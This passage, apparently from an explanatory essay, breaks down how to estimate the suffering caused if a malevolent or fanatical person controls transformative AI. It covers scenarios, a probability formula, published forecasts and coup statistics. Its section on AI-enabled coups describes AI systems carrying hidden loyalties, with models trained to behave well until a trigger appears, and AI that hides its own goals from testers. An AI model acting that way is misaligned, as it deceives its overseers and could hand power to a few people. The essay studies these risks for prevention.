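# Estimating the expected suffering from malevolent control of transformative AI

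## What the estimate is of, and why people attempt it

Malevolent control of transformative AI is a possible future in which a cruel or fanatical person commands the most powerful AI systems in the world. Estimating the expected suffering from it means putting numbers on how likely that future is and how much suffering would follow. The subject belongs to a young field that studies risks of suffering on an unprecedented scale. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing such risks.

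Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that faithfully serves him and a way of copying his mind onto a computer, so that he need never die. By their account, Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends, gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. But he needed guards, interrogators and clerks to carry out his orders, he did not control foreign powers, and he died in 1953. A ruler with obedient and very capable AI would need few of those helpers and might overpower the foreign states, and a copied mind would not have to die. Estimating the expected suffering means asking how likely anything like this is and how much suffering it would cause.

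### The terms

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The controller is the person or group whose wishes the most powerful AI systems carry out. AI is intent-aligned when it does what its controller wants, good or bad. Much AI safety research aims for intent alignment, and in the Stalin case that research has succeeded. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering on the largest scale, and warns that progress on alignment could help malevolent people control a powerful technology.

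A malevolent actor is a person with strongly elevated dark traits. Psychologists distinguish four such traits. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration. Machiavellianism is manipulation and deceit in one's own interest, with indifference to morality. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain, and it is the only trait that by definition includes a wish that others suffer. People high in one trait tend to be high in the others, so some psychologists suppose that a general "dark factor" underlies them all, much as general intelligence underlies scores on different mental tests.

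The traits come in degrees. Plenty of people flatter their superiors or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a small mishap. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for the few who would enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to secure their power. There is no natural cut-off, so anyone who estimates how often malevolent people gain control has to choose one, and the estimate depends on that choice.

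An ideological fanatic combines absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means. Hitler was plausibly both malevolent and a fanatic, but a person can be one without the other. A serial killer may have no politics, and a fanatic may be willing to die for the cause, which would be surprising in a narcissist.

An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The exact threshold varies slightly between writers. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude above the present amount, while DiGiovanni compares the suffering with all the expected future suffering that civilisation from Earth might influence. Nothing in history meets any of these thresholds, including the Gulag and the Holocaust. Baumann says factory farming does not either, although by DiGiovanni's figures people killed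 about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020 alone. A malevolent controller might also cause less suffering than an s-risk requires, for instance by keeping ten million people in torture camps for fifty years, but the estimate would still include all of that suffering.

Expected suffering is the suffering in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that malevolent control has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that if it does, the controller has a 90 percent chance of causing 100 units of suffering and a 10 percent chance of causing a million. The expected suffering is then 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about 1,001 units. Nearly all of it comes from an outcome with a one in a thousand chance, while the most likely outcome, at 99 percent, is that no malevolent controller appears and there is no suffering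 from this source. DiGiovanni's case for working on s-risks relies on the future being lopsided in this way, so that moving from the worst outcomes to a middling future would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a middling future to one with no suffering.

### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Deliberate suffering, called "agential" in the literature, happens because someone wants it, as when a sadistic dictator orders torture and enjoys it. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. For example, factory farms make animals miserable in order to produce meat and eggs as cheaply as possible. Natural suffering is not caused by a powerful agent, as when a wild animal starves or dies of disease.

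An estimate about controllers mostly excludes natural suffering, since no controller causes it. It includes the other two kinds, which don't correspond neatly to types of people. A callous ruler with no taste for torture might force vast numbers of digital minds (computer programs that can feel, if such programs are possible) to work in misery because it is efficient. A ruler without any dark traits might believe in retributivism, the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Baumann lists vengeance as a source of deliberate suffering, alongside sadism and hatred between groups.

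80,000 Hours counts harm from a powerful actor's indifference to other groups as agential, while Baumann counts it as incidental, so an estimate that borrows figures from both could count the same harm twice. Baumann's distinction is easier to apply because it depends only on whether anyone wants the suffering. It is unsettled whether agential or incidental suffering makes up more of the expected total, and Baumann puts that question first on a list for further research.

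### The argument of Althaus and Baumann

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often reach power, have done great harm with it, and could do far more with advanced technology.

Althaus and Baumann's evidence that malevolent people reach power is mainly a list of dictators that includes Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu. They add that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because narcissism and Machiavellianism often bring an obsession with power and fame, and partly because these traits may help people gain power. The list shows that malevolent people can get to the top, but it can't be used to estimate how often rulers are malevolent, because it leaves out those who were not. Althaus and Baumann name some autocrats who seem to have had better characters, among them Atatürk, Lee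 Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius.

Nobody disputes that the Holocaust, the Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution happened under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, the three worst names on the list. It is less clear how much of the harm came from their characters. Unstable states and extremist ideologies are the obvious rival causes, and Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They also caution that a historian who knows that a leader killed millions will more readily notice signs of a dark personality. Their best argument that character matters is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did much less harm. This is decent evidence that character plays some part, but three leaders of one country in different decades are too few to show how large a part.

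The step from history to AI rests on reasoning alone. A malevolent person or small group might gain control of the Earth and eventually of space beyond it. If the ruler no longer had to die, their control could last indefinitely, which researchers call lock-in, and nobody could restrain a sadistic ruler. Althaus and Baumann also describe less direct routes to harm. Malevolent people take more risks, so if they led an AI project, they would be more likely to ignore warning signs and release a system that no one controls. They are probably also more willing to make threats, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. Because of this breadth, the topic page *Risks from malevolent actors* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, treats malevolence as a risk factor that worsens many dangers rather than as a separate danger. An estimate of the suffering under a malevolent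 controller leaves out most of the indirect harm.

Althaus and Baumann give no probability that a malevolent person will control transformative AI and no estimate of how much suffering would result. The figures they do give concern side matters. For example, they discuss whether future parents could select against dark traits, and put genetic influence at roughly 30 to 50 percent of the variation in adult personality. They also link malevolent leaders to broader dangers such as great-power war, but they call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in them.

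### Why people want a number

Without numbers it is hard to say how much attention this danger deserves next to others. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* calls it unclear how large the problem is compared with other issues. On s-risks in general, 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely than human extinction, and gives this as part of the reason for concentrating on extinction. DiGiovanni agrees about the probabilities, at least for the worst s-risks. But probabilities alone settle a comparison only when the harms are of similar size, and here they may differ enormously. (Even a perfect estimate of suffering would leave one question over, namely how to weigh suffering against the happiness that extinction would prevent. That is a matter of ethics.)

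Some practical choices depend on the figures. An AI that escapes human control might cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, and an AI that obeys humans might serve a sadist. Progress on alignment makes the first danger less likely and the second more likely. Nobody can judge whether that progress lowers expected suffering overall without at least a rough estimate of the size of each danger.

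An estimate also shows which assumption affects the result most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a controller being malevolent is between 5 and 10 percent, while guesses about the number of victims range from a million to a trillion. Better research on psychology could then change the estimate by up to a factor of two, and better knowledge of the number of victims could change it by up to a factor of a million. It would therefore make little sense to spend the whole research budget on psychology.

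A more natural unit for this estimate than deaths is the person-year of severe suffering, meaning one being in agony for one year, because a controller who wants people to suffer has a reason to keep them alive. Ten million prisoners in torture camps for fifty years would add up to 500 million person-years. Using this unit involves some hard decisions that are easy to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer, and since a powerful AI might run huge numbers of them, the answer could change the total by many factors of ten. Adding up years also treats a million years of agony for one being as equal to one year each for a million beings. And some ethical views give extreme suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of milder suffering could outweigh it. Counting only severe suffering avoids having to weigh the two against each other, but leaves out a great deal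 of ordinary misery under a tyrant.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

The main reason to distrust an estimate of this kind is that several of its inputs have no track record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes the full case for human extinction forecasts. A forecaster can defend a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. Astronomers can defend their probabilities for asteroid strikes because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and there is no reliable theory.

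A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much either. AI as Normal Technology compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the other would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who regularly gives one-in-a-million events a 1 percent chance could therefore keep an excellent record.

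The objection applies to some parts of an estimate for malevolent control more than others. There is some historical evidence on how often individuals seize a state, and some psychological evidence on how common dark traits are. But there are no past cases to show what a sadist would do with machines that obey every order.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces rule it out. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance. Asked for a plain probability, you might say 1/3, going by the faces you have seen. With AI catastrophes the gap is very wide. Two people may both say 25 percent, one with evidence that is 25 percent for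 and 75 percent against, the other with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and ignorance about the rest. Lohn also cites a study in which a sceptical group and a worried group gave probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI that differed by a factor of 250.

Defenders of estimates reply that people who decline to write down a number still rely on one implicitly. A foundation that funds work on extinction but not on malevolent control has in effect judged the expected suffering too small to bother with, or the work too unlikely to reduce it. If it never states that judgement, critics can't find the assumption behind it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal grants that every estimate of existential risk contains some made-up numbers, and asks people to keep track of which results come from data and which from invention.

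The reply is right that a funder must weigh the danger somehow, but that doesn't make the weight accurate. A published figure can also persuade people who would have dismissed a hunch. AI as Normal Technology objects to such forecasts only in public policy, where officials owe an explanation to the people their policies burden. It accepts them as academic work and grants that they may help companies and other private decision makers. A wide range with its guesses marked as guesses can help a researcher choose what to study next, but a government would need much more than that to justify restricting the release of AI models.

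## Earlier estimates, and how to split the question into parts

Nobody appears to have published an estimate that covers every step from the chance of malevolent control to the amount of suffering that would follow. Existing work consists of a list of ways such control could come about, some scores out of ten, and a few probabilities for similar events. These are still useful because they show which steps an estimate needs and how easy it is to borrow a figure that measures something else.

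### Buhler's tree of conditions

The fullest breakdown is in Buhler (2023), *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Buhler counts people as malevolent if they value harm for its own sake, whether as punishment, conflict, destruction or death. Someone who causes a catastrophe in order to make paperclips doesn't count, so the breakdown covers deliberate suffering but leaves out most incidental suffering.

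Buhler imagines two organisations. AliceLab is the leading AI company. It has no malevolent intentions and is close to releasing the first AGI. RedQueenLab is a malevolent rival, which might be one person in a bedroom. Humanity has to develop AGI in the first place, and then at least one of these things has to happen:

- RedQueenLab builds its own AGI, having been a serious competitor all along, and commits no crime on the way.
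- RedQueenLab builds its AGI with AliceLab's secrets. Its own people may steal them by hacking, bribery or infiltration, or some unconnected criminal may steal them and then sell or publish them.
- A malevolent person gains authorised control of AliceLab's AGI, either as an employee with a decisive say or as a member of a political institution that can coerce the company.
- A malevolent outsider attacks AliceLab's AGI and corrupts it beyond recovery. This is unauthorised control.
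- A person with milder harmful aims tries to use an AGI, and the aims turn into something much worse.

If RedQueenLab does the building, its AGI must also survive its first encounter with any other AGI, which might overpower it at once.

By definition, the milder aims could not cause a long-term catastrophe as they stand, but they might get worse through idealisation or error. In idealisation, the AI works out what its controller would want after much more knowledge and reflection, and acts on that. A man who wants his enemies punished might turn out, on reflection, to want every wrongdoer in history punished. In the case of error, the AI learns a distorted version of what its controller wanted. Alternatively, the person may not try to give an AI their own values at all, and may instead reverse the values of AliceLab's AGI or build an opponent to it. If the original AGI aimed for as much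 welfare as possible for as many beings as possible, the reversed one would aim for the opposite. Buhler points out that this works only if the original AGI's values cover both welfare and the number of beings affected.

The same tree can serve for wars between AIs, with a taste for conflict in place of the wish for harm.

Buhler did not assign probabilities to the branches, leaving that as an open question for other researchers. As it stands, the tree is more useful to AliceLab's head of security than to anyone estimating suffering. For example, it distinguishes RedQueenLab stealing the secrets from RedQueenLab buying them from a thief, which matters for security but makes no difference to the victims. The tree also ends once an AI has harmful aims, so it has no branches for how much of the world the AI controls, how long it keeps control, or what it does there.

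### Martin's scores and the survey behind them

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, gets closer to numbers. Samuel Martin tells a series of stories in which people bring about a disaster with AI that more or less obeys them, and gives each story two scores from 1 to 10. Plausibility is how likely the story is, given a baseline world ten to twenty years away in which AI has advanced gradually and changed most of the economy. Severity is how likely the story is to end in existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. A 10 stands for certainty. These six stories come closest to malevolent control:

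| Story | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell on Earth | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| 2084 | China turns totalitarian, gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | Radical groups and authoritarian states spread a totalitarian ideology through trade, propaganda and surveillance | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | Western democracies bring in mass surveillance against terrorism and never end it | 3 | 4 |
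| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and takes over the world before a rival can | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people with no work and no political power | 6 | 4 |

By Martin's own account, the scores rest on intuition, and a plausibility score of 2 does not mean a 20 percent probability. Martin gives a 7 to a story about unreliable AI products but warns that this doesn't make it more than 50 percent likely. Hell on Earth and a story in which terrorists use AI to make bioweapons both get an 8 for severity, although Martin thinks Hell on Earth could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. Because the severity scale stops at certain catastrophe, it can't distinguish extinction from a world of extreme suffering, the distinction that matters most for an estimate of suffering.

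Martin's reasons are more useful than the scores themselves. Martin considers world totalitarianism fairly unlikely because totalitarian states are historically rare, and ranks war as the bigger threat. In the 2084 scenario, China would need a military lead worth a century or more of progress, enough to be confident of winning a nuclear war. Its rulers would also have to want to rule the whole world, as Hitler plausibly did and most rulers apparently don't. The company in Authoritarian Pivotal Act gets a lower severity score because people farsighted enough to carry out such a takeover would probably value human survival, though Martin adds that it would be extremely foolish to rely on their good motives. An ideology that spreads by persuasion is also likely to be less abhorrent than one that an army imposes, since fewer people would freely adopt the worst ideologies. If all this is right,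 the way someone comes to power is evidence about what they will do with it, so an estimate shouldn't use one figure for malevolence across all routes.

Martin's starting point was a survey, from around 2020, of researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance. The 75 respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. Their median for deliberate misuse, not counting war, was between 10 and 12.5 percent. War and three kinds of failure by the AI systems themselves got medians in the same range, and "other scenarios" got 20 percent. Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians, and for every cause at least one person gave 70 percent or more. On a confidence scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random, the median respondent chose 2.

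Misuse in that survey includes cases where nobody gains control, such as a lone terrorist killing everyone with a virus. The 11 percent figure is also conditional on a catastrophe, so it needs multiplying by the chance of one. The database of existential risk estimates that Aird (2020) compiled includes the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Ord's figure should not be used as the multiplier, because it is about AI that does not do what people want, while malevolent control requires AI that does what one person wants.

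### Probabilities for neighbouring events

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He quotes the figure from a book chapter in a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics website, and admits that it is an informed guess. It averages about half a percent per century, but there is no reason to think the risk is spread evenly, and most of it might well fall in the century when transformative AI arrives. The estimate covers every cause of world totalitarianism, with or without AI, and includes regimes that are merely drab and frightening as well as those that torture millions of people.

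Caplan thought one likely route was that exaggerated fears of doom would persuade countries to unite under a world government. Freedom in Security is much the same scenario with AI added, and neither scenario requires a malevolent founder.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used a shorter horizon and estimated the chance that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in any single year of the following ten. Six members gave probabilities from 1 to 40 percent, and the group's combined figure was 10 percent. One member assumed a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent. Splitting the question this way shows which assumptions a sceptic could dispute. Another member reported wavering between 0.2 and 20 percent, without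 a similar breakdown. The forecasters counted only deaths, so their estimates leave out victims kept alive in torment.

Very few estimates address suffering itself. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a probability of about 70 percent that if humans or their descendants colonise space, this will cause more suffering than it reduces. He presents the number as a personal judgement and sets no time limit. The estimate covers only whether suffering would increase on balance, not by how much. Most of the suffering he has in mind would not require a cruel ruler, since it would come from wild animals on newly settled planets, simulated minds, and processes inside computers that resemble pain closely enough to matter. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, argues that the probability of s-risks may not be negligible but gives no number, so it could be one in ten or one in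 ten thousand.

Such figures are hard to average meaningfully. Aird warns that many of the estimators in the database had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers, so ten similar figures might amount to two or three independent opinions. The figures also measure different things over different periods. Some estimators have very little confidence in their own numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who once put the expected loss from alignment failures at about 10 percent of the future's value, said that if someone asked again "you'll get all different numbers".

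### The formula

Since no borrowed figure will do, the estimate has to come from separate parts. One way to combine them is this:

Expected suffering = the sum, over all control scenarios c and motives m, of P(c) × P(m given c) × s × a × d × f × i

The parts are easier to grasp in a small case. Suppose that the parents in a town worry about a cruel head teacher.

- **P(c)** is the chance of a particular control scenario. In the town, it might be the chance that a head gets to run a school with no governors to answer to. With AI, it might be the chance that one person gains sole control, for example through a coup with AI in place of soldiers.
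- **P(m given c)** is the chance that whoever is in control has a particular motive, given how they got there. A head who got the job after interviews and references is less likely to be a bully than one who forced out three colleagues to get it.
- **s** is the share of all resources that the controller holds. A head who runs one of four equal schools has a quarter. For an AI controller the resources are mainly energy, computing power, land and labour.
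- **a** is the chance that the controller acts on the motive on a large scale. Some heads would love to bring back the cane and never do, because the parents would object or because the roof is leaking and they have no time.
- **d** is the chance that the arrangement lasts. The council might sack the head after one term.
- **f** is the fraction of the controller's resources that goes to uses that produce suffering. Even a vicious head spends most of the budget on heating and salaries. If a tenth of it goes on punishments, f is 0.1.
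- **i** is the suffering that each unit of those resources produces, compared with the worst possible. An hour of writing lines and an hour of beatings take the same amount of staff time, but the beatings have a much higher i.

The values of s, a, d, f and i may differ for each combination of scenario and motive. A fanatic who rules the world would probably spend more of its resources on camps than a narcissist who mostly wants monuments would.

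The result is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that somebody is certain to control everything permanently and use all of it to cause the worst possible suffering. Multiplying the result by the number of person-years in that worst case gives person-years of severe suffering. Nobody knows how many person-years the worst case contains, mostly because of doubts about digital minds, but you can compare two dangers without that number if they share the same worst case.

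Total suffering can be large even when f or i is small. Tomasik points out that life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off. A civilisation that collected much more of it could run so many more minds that total suffering would rise unless suffering were extremely rare among them. If a ruler spent a thousandth of a star's energy on torture, f would be low, but the number of victims would be enormous.

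History offers limited evidence on d. On Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's Reich fell in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists the usual causes of collapse as war, resistance and failed succession. Althaus and Baumann imagine an undying ruler with obedient AI, who might be safe from all three. So the historical record probably makes d look lower than it would be under sole control, and is a better guide to a world with several powers.

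Because d is the chance that a regime lasts, a regime that collapses after fifty years adds nothing to the total. This hardly matters if lasting regimes go on for millions of years. But if you care mainly about the next century, the estimate would leave out fifty years of torture camps, so d should instead be the fraction of the century for which the regime is likely to survive.

The formula puts control before motive, while Buhler's tree starts with a malevolent person and then covers how that person could get hold of an AGI. Both orders would give the same answer if every probability were right, but starting with control is easier. There are a great many malevolent people, nearly all of whom have no chance of controlling an AGI, and it's very hard to estimate how many might be exceptions. Far fewer people could plausibly end up in command of the most powerful AI, and something is known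 about how such people rise.

### How fine to cut, and how to avoid counting twice

Each control scenario needs one probability, and each pair of scenario and motive needs six more numbers, so three scenarios and three motives require 57 numbers. Buhler's tree has nine separate routes if you count every way of stealing secrets, taking control and turning milder aims into worse ones. With four motives, those routes would require 225 numbers. Nobody has well-founded estimates for all of them, and most would be copies of each other.

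Splitting the question into too few parts also causes errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cruel controllers hold the whole world and have an 80 percent chance of lasting, while the other half hold a tenth of the world and have a 10 percent chance. Calculated separately, s × d is 0.8 for the first group and 0.01 for the second, an average of 0.405. If you lump the groups together, you multiply an average share of 0.55 by an average chance of 0.45 and get about 0.25, which is nearly 40 percent too low. Large holdings and long duration tend to go together, and multiplying the two averages leaves out that correlation.

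A sensible rule is to separate two scenarios only when some later factor would differ between them. Stolen and bought secrets can share a line in the estimate, but conquest by a state and a takeover by a frightened company should have separate lines if Martin is right that they bring different people to power. It is also wise to include a line for scenarios that nobody has thought of. In the survey that Martin used, "other scenarios" had a higher median than any named cause.

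Overlap is harder to spot. Samotsvety let one event count under several headings, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count as AI, as biological weapons and as war. The probabilities on the group's list add up to about 98 percent, far higher than the chance that at least one of the disasters happens. This does no harm in a list that people read line by line, but the formula adds its lines together. If a general stole a company's AI, used it to overthrow the government and then conquered neighbouring countries, an estimator with separate lines for theft, coups and wars could count the same victims three times.

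Sorting scenarios by who holds power at a fixed date, such as twenty years after transformative AI arrives, avoids double counting. How they gained power then matters only for judging their motives. The general appears once, either under sole control or as one of several powers. Motives also need categories that don't overlap, because one person can be both malevolent and fanatical. Four categories are enough: malevolent only, fanatical only, both, and neither. The "neither" category is needed to cover retributivists and rulers who cause only incidental suffering.

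The factors can also overlap. For example, a ruler might want revenge on a few hundred personal enemies and nobody else. You could give this ruler a low value of a, because nothing happens on a large scale, or a high a and a tiny f, because the revenge uses almost no resources. Either is fine, but lowering both for the same reason discounts the danger twice. If each discount is a factor of a thousand, the final figure is a thousand times too small.

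## The chance that one person or a small group gains control

P(c), the first factor in the formula, is the chance that one person or a small group, malevolent or not, ends up commanding the most powerful AI systems. Most of the published work on it is about coups, because an illegal seizure of a state is the closest historical precedent for what people fear. But a coup in one country doesn't give anyone control of the world, and a ruler already in power when transformative AI arrives doesn't need a coup. So the estimate needs the chance that a few people control a leading country, the chance that they keep control of it and its AI, and the chance that the country then dominates all the others.

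### Why advanced AI would make it easier

Like other rulers, Stalin needed guards and clerks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that every ruler's need for helpers spreads power through society. An American president who wanted the army's help with a coup would face officers who are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

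AI that outperforms the best human experts could replace them. If the makers of an AI workforce train it to obey whoever heads the institution, the head no longer has to persuade people to carry out orders. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

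A hidden loyalty would be harder to spot. An AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Researchers have trained simple models that behave well until a particular signal appears, though Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that testers would probably catch such a model. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he predicts that workable hidden loyalties will arrive before AI systems can hide goals of their own. People who want to hide a loyalty can devote a large research effort to it, whereas an AI with its own secret goals would have to pass the same tests without help.

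A handful of executives or officials might also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. Davidson estimates that AI running on 1 percent of a leading company's computing power could do the work of a million capable people. The size of this advantage depends on how fast AI progresses and how close behind rivals are.

These arguments make a good case that seizing power would become easier, but they don't establish how many people would try or how many would succeed. The blogger Scott Alexander cannot see how the company version would work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he says a chief executive would need help from members of the team that shapes the AI's values and from the security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes. He compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political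 enemies through deliberate medical errors, a kind of conspiracy that is rare and difficult.

Davidson answers that the AI replaces the conspirators, so one person might seize control alone. This works only once AI does nearly all of a company's research. Davidson also admits other obstacles, since armed forces will probably use hundreds of different systems, with reviewers looking for flaws in each, and a better test might expose a hidden loyalty years later. A head of state has fewer technical problems because they can act openly and claim legal authority at every step. Alexander finds this kind of takeover scarier, but thinks the American public would have many chances to see what was happening and stop it.

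### Published probabilities

Few people have estimated the chance that one person or a small group gains control. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but describes the probability only as "high enough to be very concerning". Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a figure in April 2025 but gave AXRP one in August. More formally, a panel of AI experts answered questions about democracy in a survey conducted in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table also includes Alexander's figure and Caplan's guess about world totalitarianism.

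| Source | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the US | None given | About 10% |
| Davidson, to 80,000 Hours | A tiny group seizes control of the US | None given | Not confident that it is below 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | 2040 | About 25% |
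| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | At least three of the eight do, if AI progress is rapid | 2040 | 5% |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Abhorrent regime, partly misaligned AI or a disaster permanently curtails human potential, if AI has not eliminated humanity | None given | 30% |
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts a thousand years or more | 1,000 years | 5% |

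Davidson calls the 10 percent estimate "very made up". Asked to explain it, Davidson listed some conditions that seem fairly likely, such as very few companies building superintelligent AI, and then gave a chance of roughly 40 percent each to somebody powerful deciding to do something egregious and to that attempt working. Those two steps together have a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4), so the other conditions must have a joint chance of a little over 60 percent for the total to be 10 percent.

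Davidson then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because companies and heads of state offer separate routes to control. If each route had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.84², or 29 percent. A sceptic like Alexander might put each step at 10 percent and get 1 percent for each route. The breakdown is a decent way to find where two people disagree, but it is too imprecise to show that 10 percent is a better estimate than 3 or 25 percent.

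The panel's forecast can be compared with Davidson's by converting it to a probability for each country. If each of the eight democracies (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) has the same, independent chance of turning authoritarian by 2040, a 25 percent chance that two or more do so implies about 12 percent for each country. The chance of three or more would then be 6 percent, close to the median expert's 5 percent.

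The panel's figure agrees only roughly with Davidson, and it assumes rapid AI progress. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The forecasters were also predicting scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and a country can score very low while hundreds of generals, party bosses and tycoons share power. A small group could also gain control without moving the index much. In March 2026, Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future in which American elections go on as usual while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

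Alexander's 30 percent is the hardest estimate to use. It applies only if the first AIs that humanity could no longer stop don't eliminate humanity. Alexander considers that 80 percent likely, so the overall figure is 24 percent. Alexander doesn't say how much of the 24 percent is due to abhorrent regimes. If a third were, they would account for 8 percent, and P(c) would have to be larger because it also includes controllers with decent values.

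### What the history of coups adds

The standard dataset on coups comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who presented it in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, there were 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how rulers lose office, reports that 245 of them, or half, succeeded.

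About 160 countries over 75 years make 12,000 country-years, so the average country had a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt in any given year and a 2 percent chance of a successful one. At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one successful coup over twenty years is 33 percent.

That figure doesn't apply to the US. The attempts cluster heavily in certain countries, with 23 in Bolivia and 20 in Argentina. Davidson notes that successful coups tended to happen in states that were only partly democratic, and Hadshar says they almost never happen in mature democracies.

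Laplace's rule estimates a rate from a record with no events by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If 25 mature democracies have gone 75 years without a successful coup, that makes 1,875 country-years, and the rule gives a rate of 1 in 1,877 per country per year, or about 1 percent per country over twenty years. Chile is a disputed case. It had been a democracy for four decades when its army took over in 1973, and counting it as mature would double the rate.

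The definition of a coup matters about as much. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, nearly twice as many as Powell and Thyne. A few extra years can't explain most of that gap, so it must come from what each team counts as a coup. The success rates are closer, at 54 percent of attempts in the Cline Center's data and 50 percent in Powell and Thyne's. But the Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, and an unknown number were never discovered.

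The historical record of coups could easily understate the chance of a takeover using AI. Powell and Thyne count only attempts to unseat the leader, so their data leave out leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. Hugo Chávez began doing this after he came to office in Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years. Coups are also rare in rich democracies partly because they would have no real chance of success. People who have never considered one might do so if obedient machines gave them a good chance of winning.

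It could also be too high. A coup counts as a success in the data if its leaders hold power for seven days, while a controller of transformative AI would have to hold on for years. In Ghana, one military government met so much resistance across society that it handed power back to more democratic rulers. Even a general who stays in power depends on thousands of other people, so few of the 245 successful coups can have produced control close to what AI might give.

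People also have more warning this time. Davidson thinks a seizure probably won't happen, mainly because many people hold some power today, can see the danger coming, and would lose out if one group took everything. For the US, the coup record therefore supports a low estimate of about 1 percent over twenty years, but it can't rule out Davidson's 10 percent because it includes no cases with machine soldiers.

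### Who controls the leading companies

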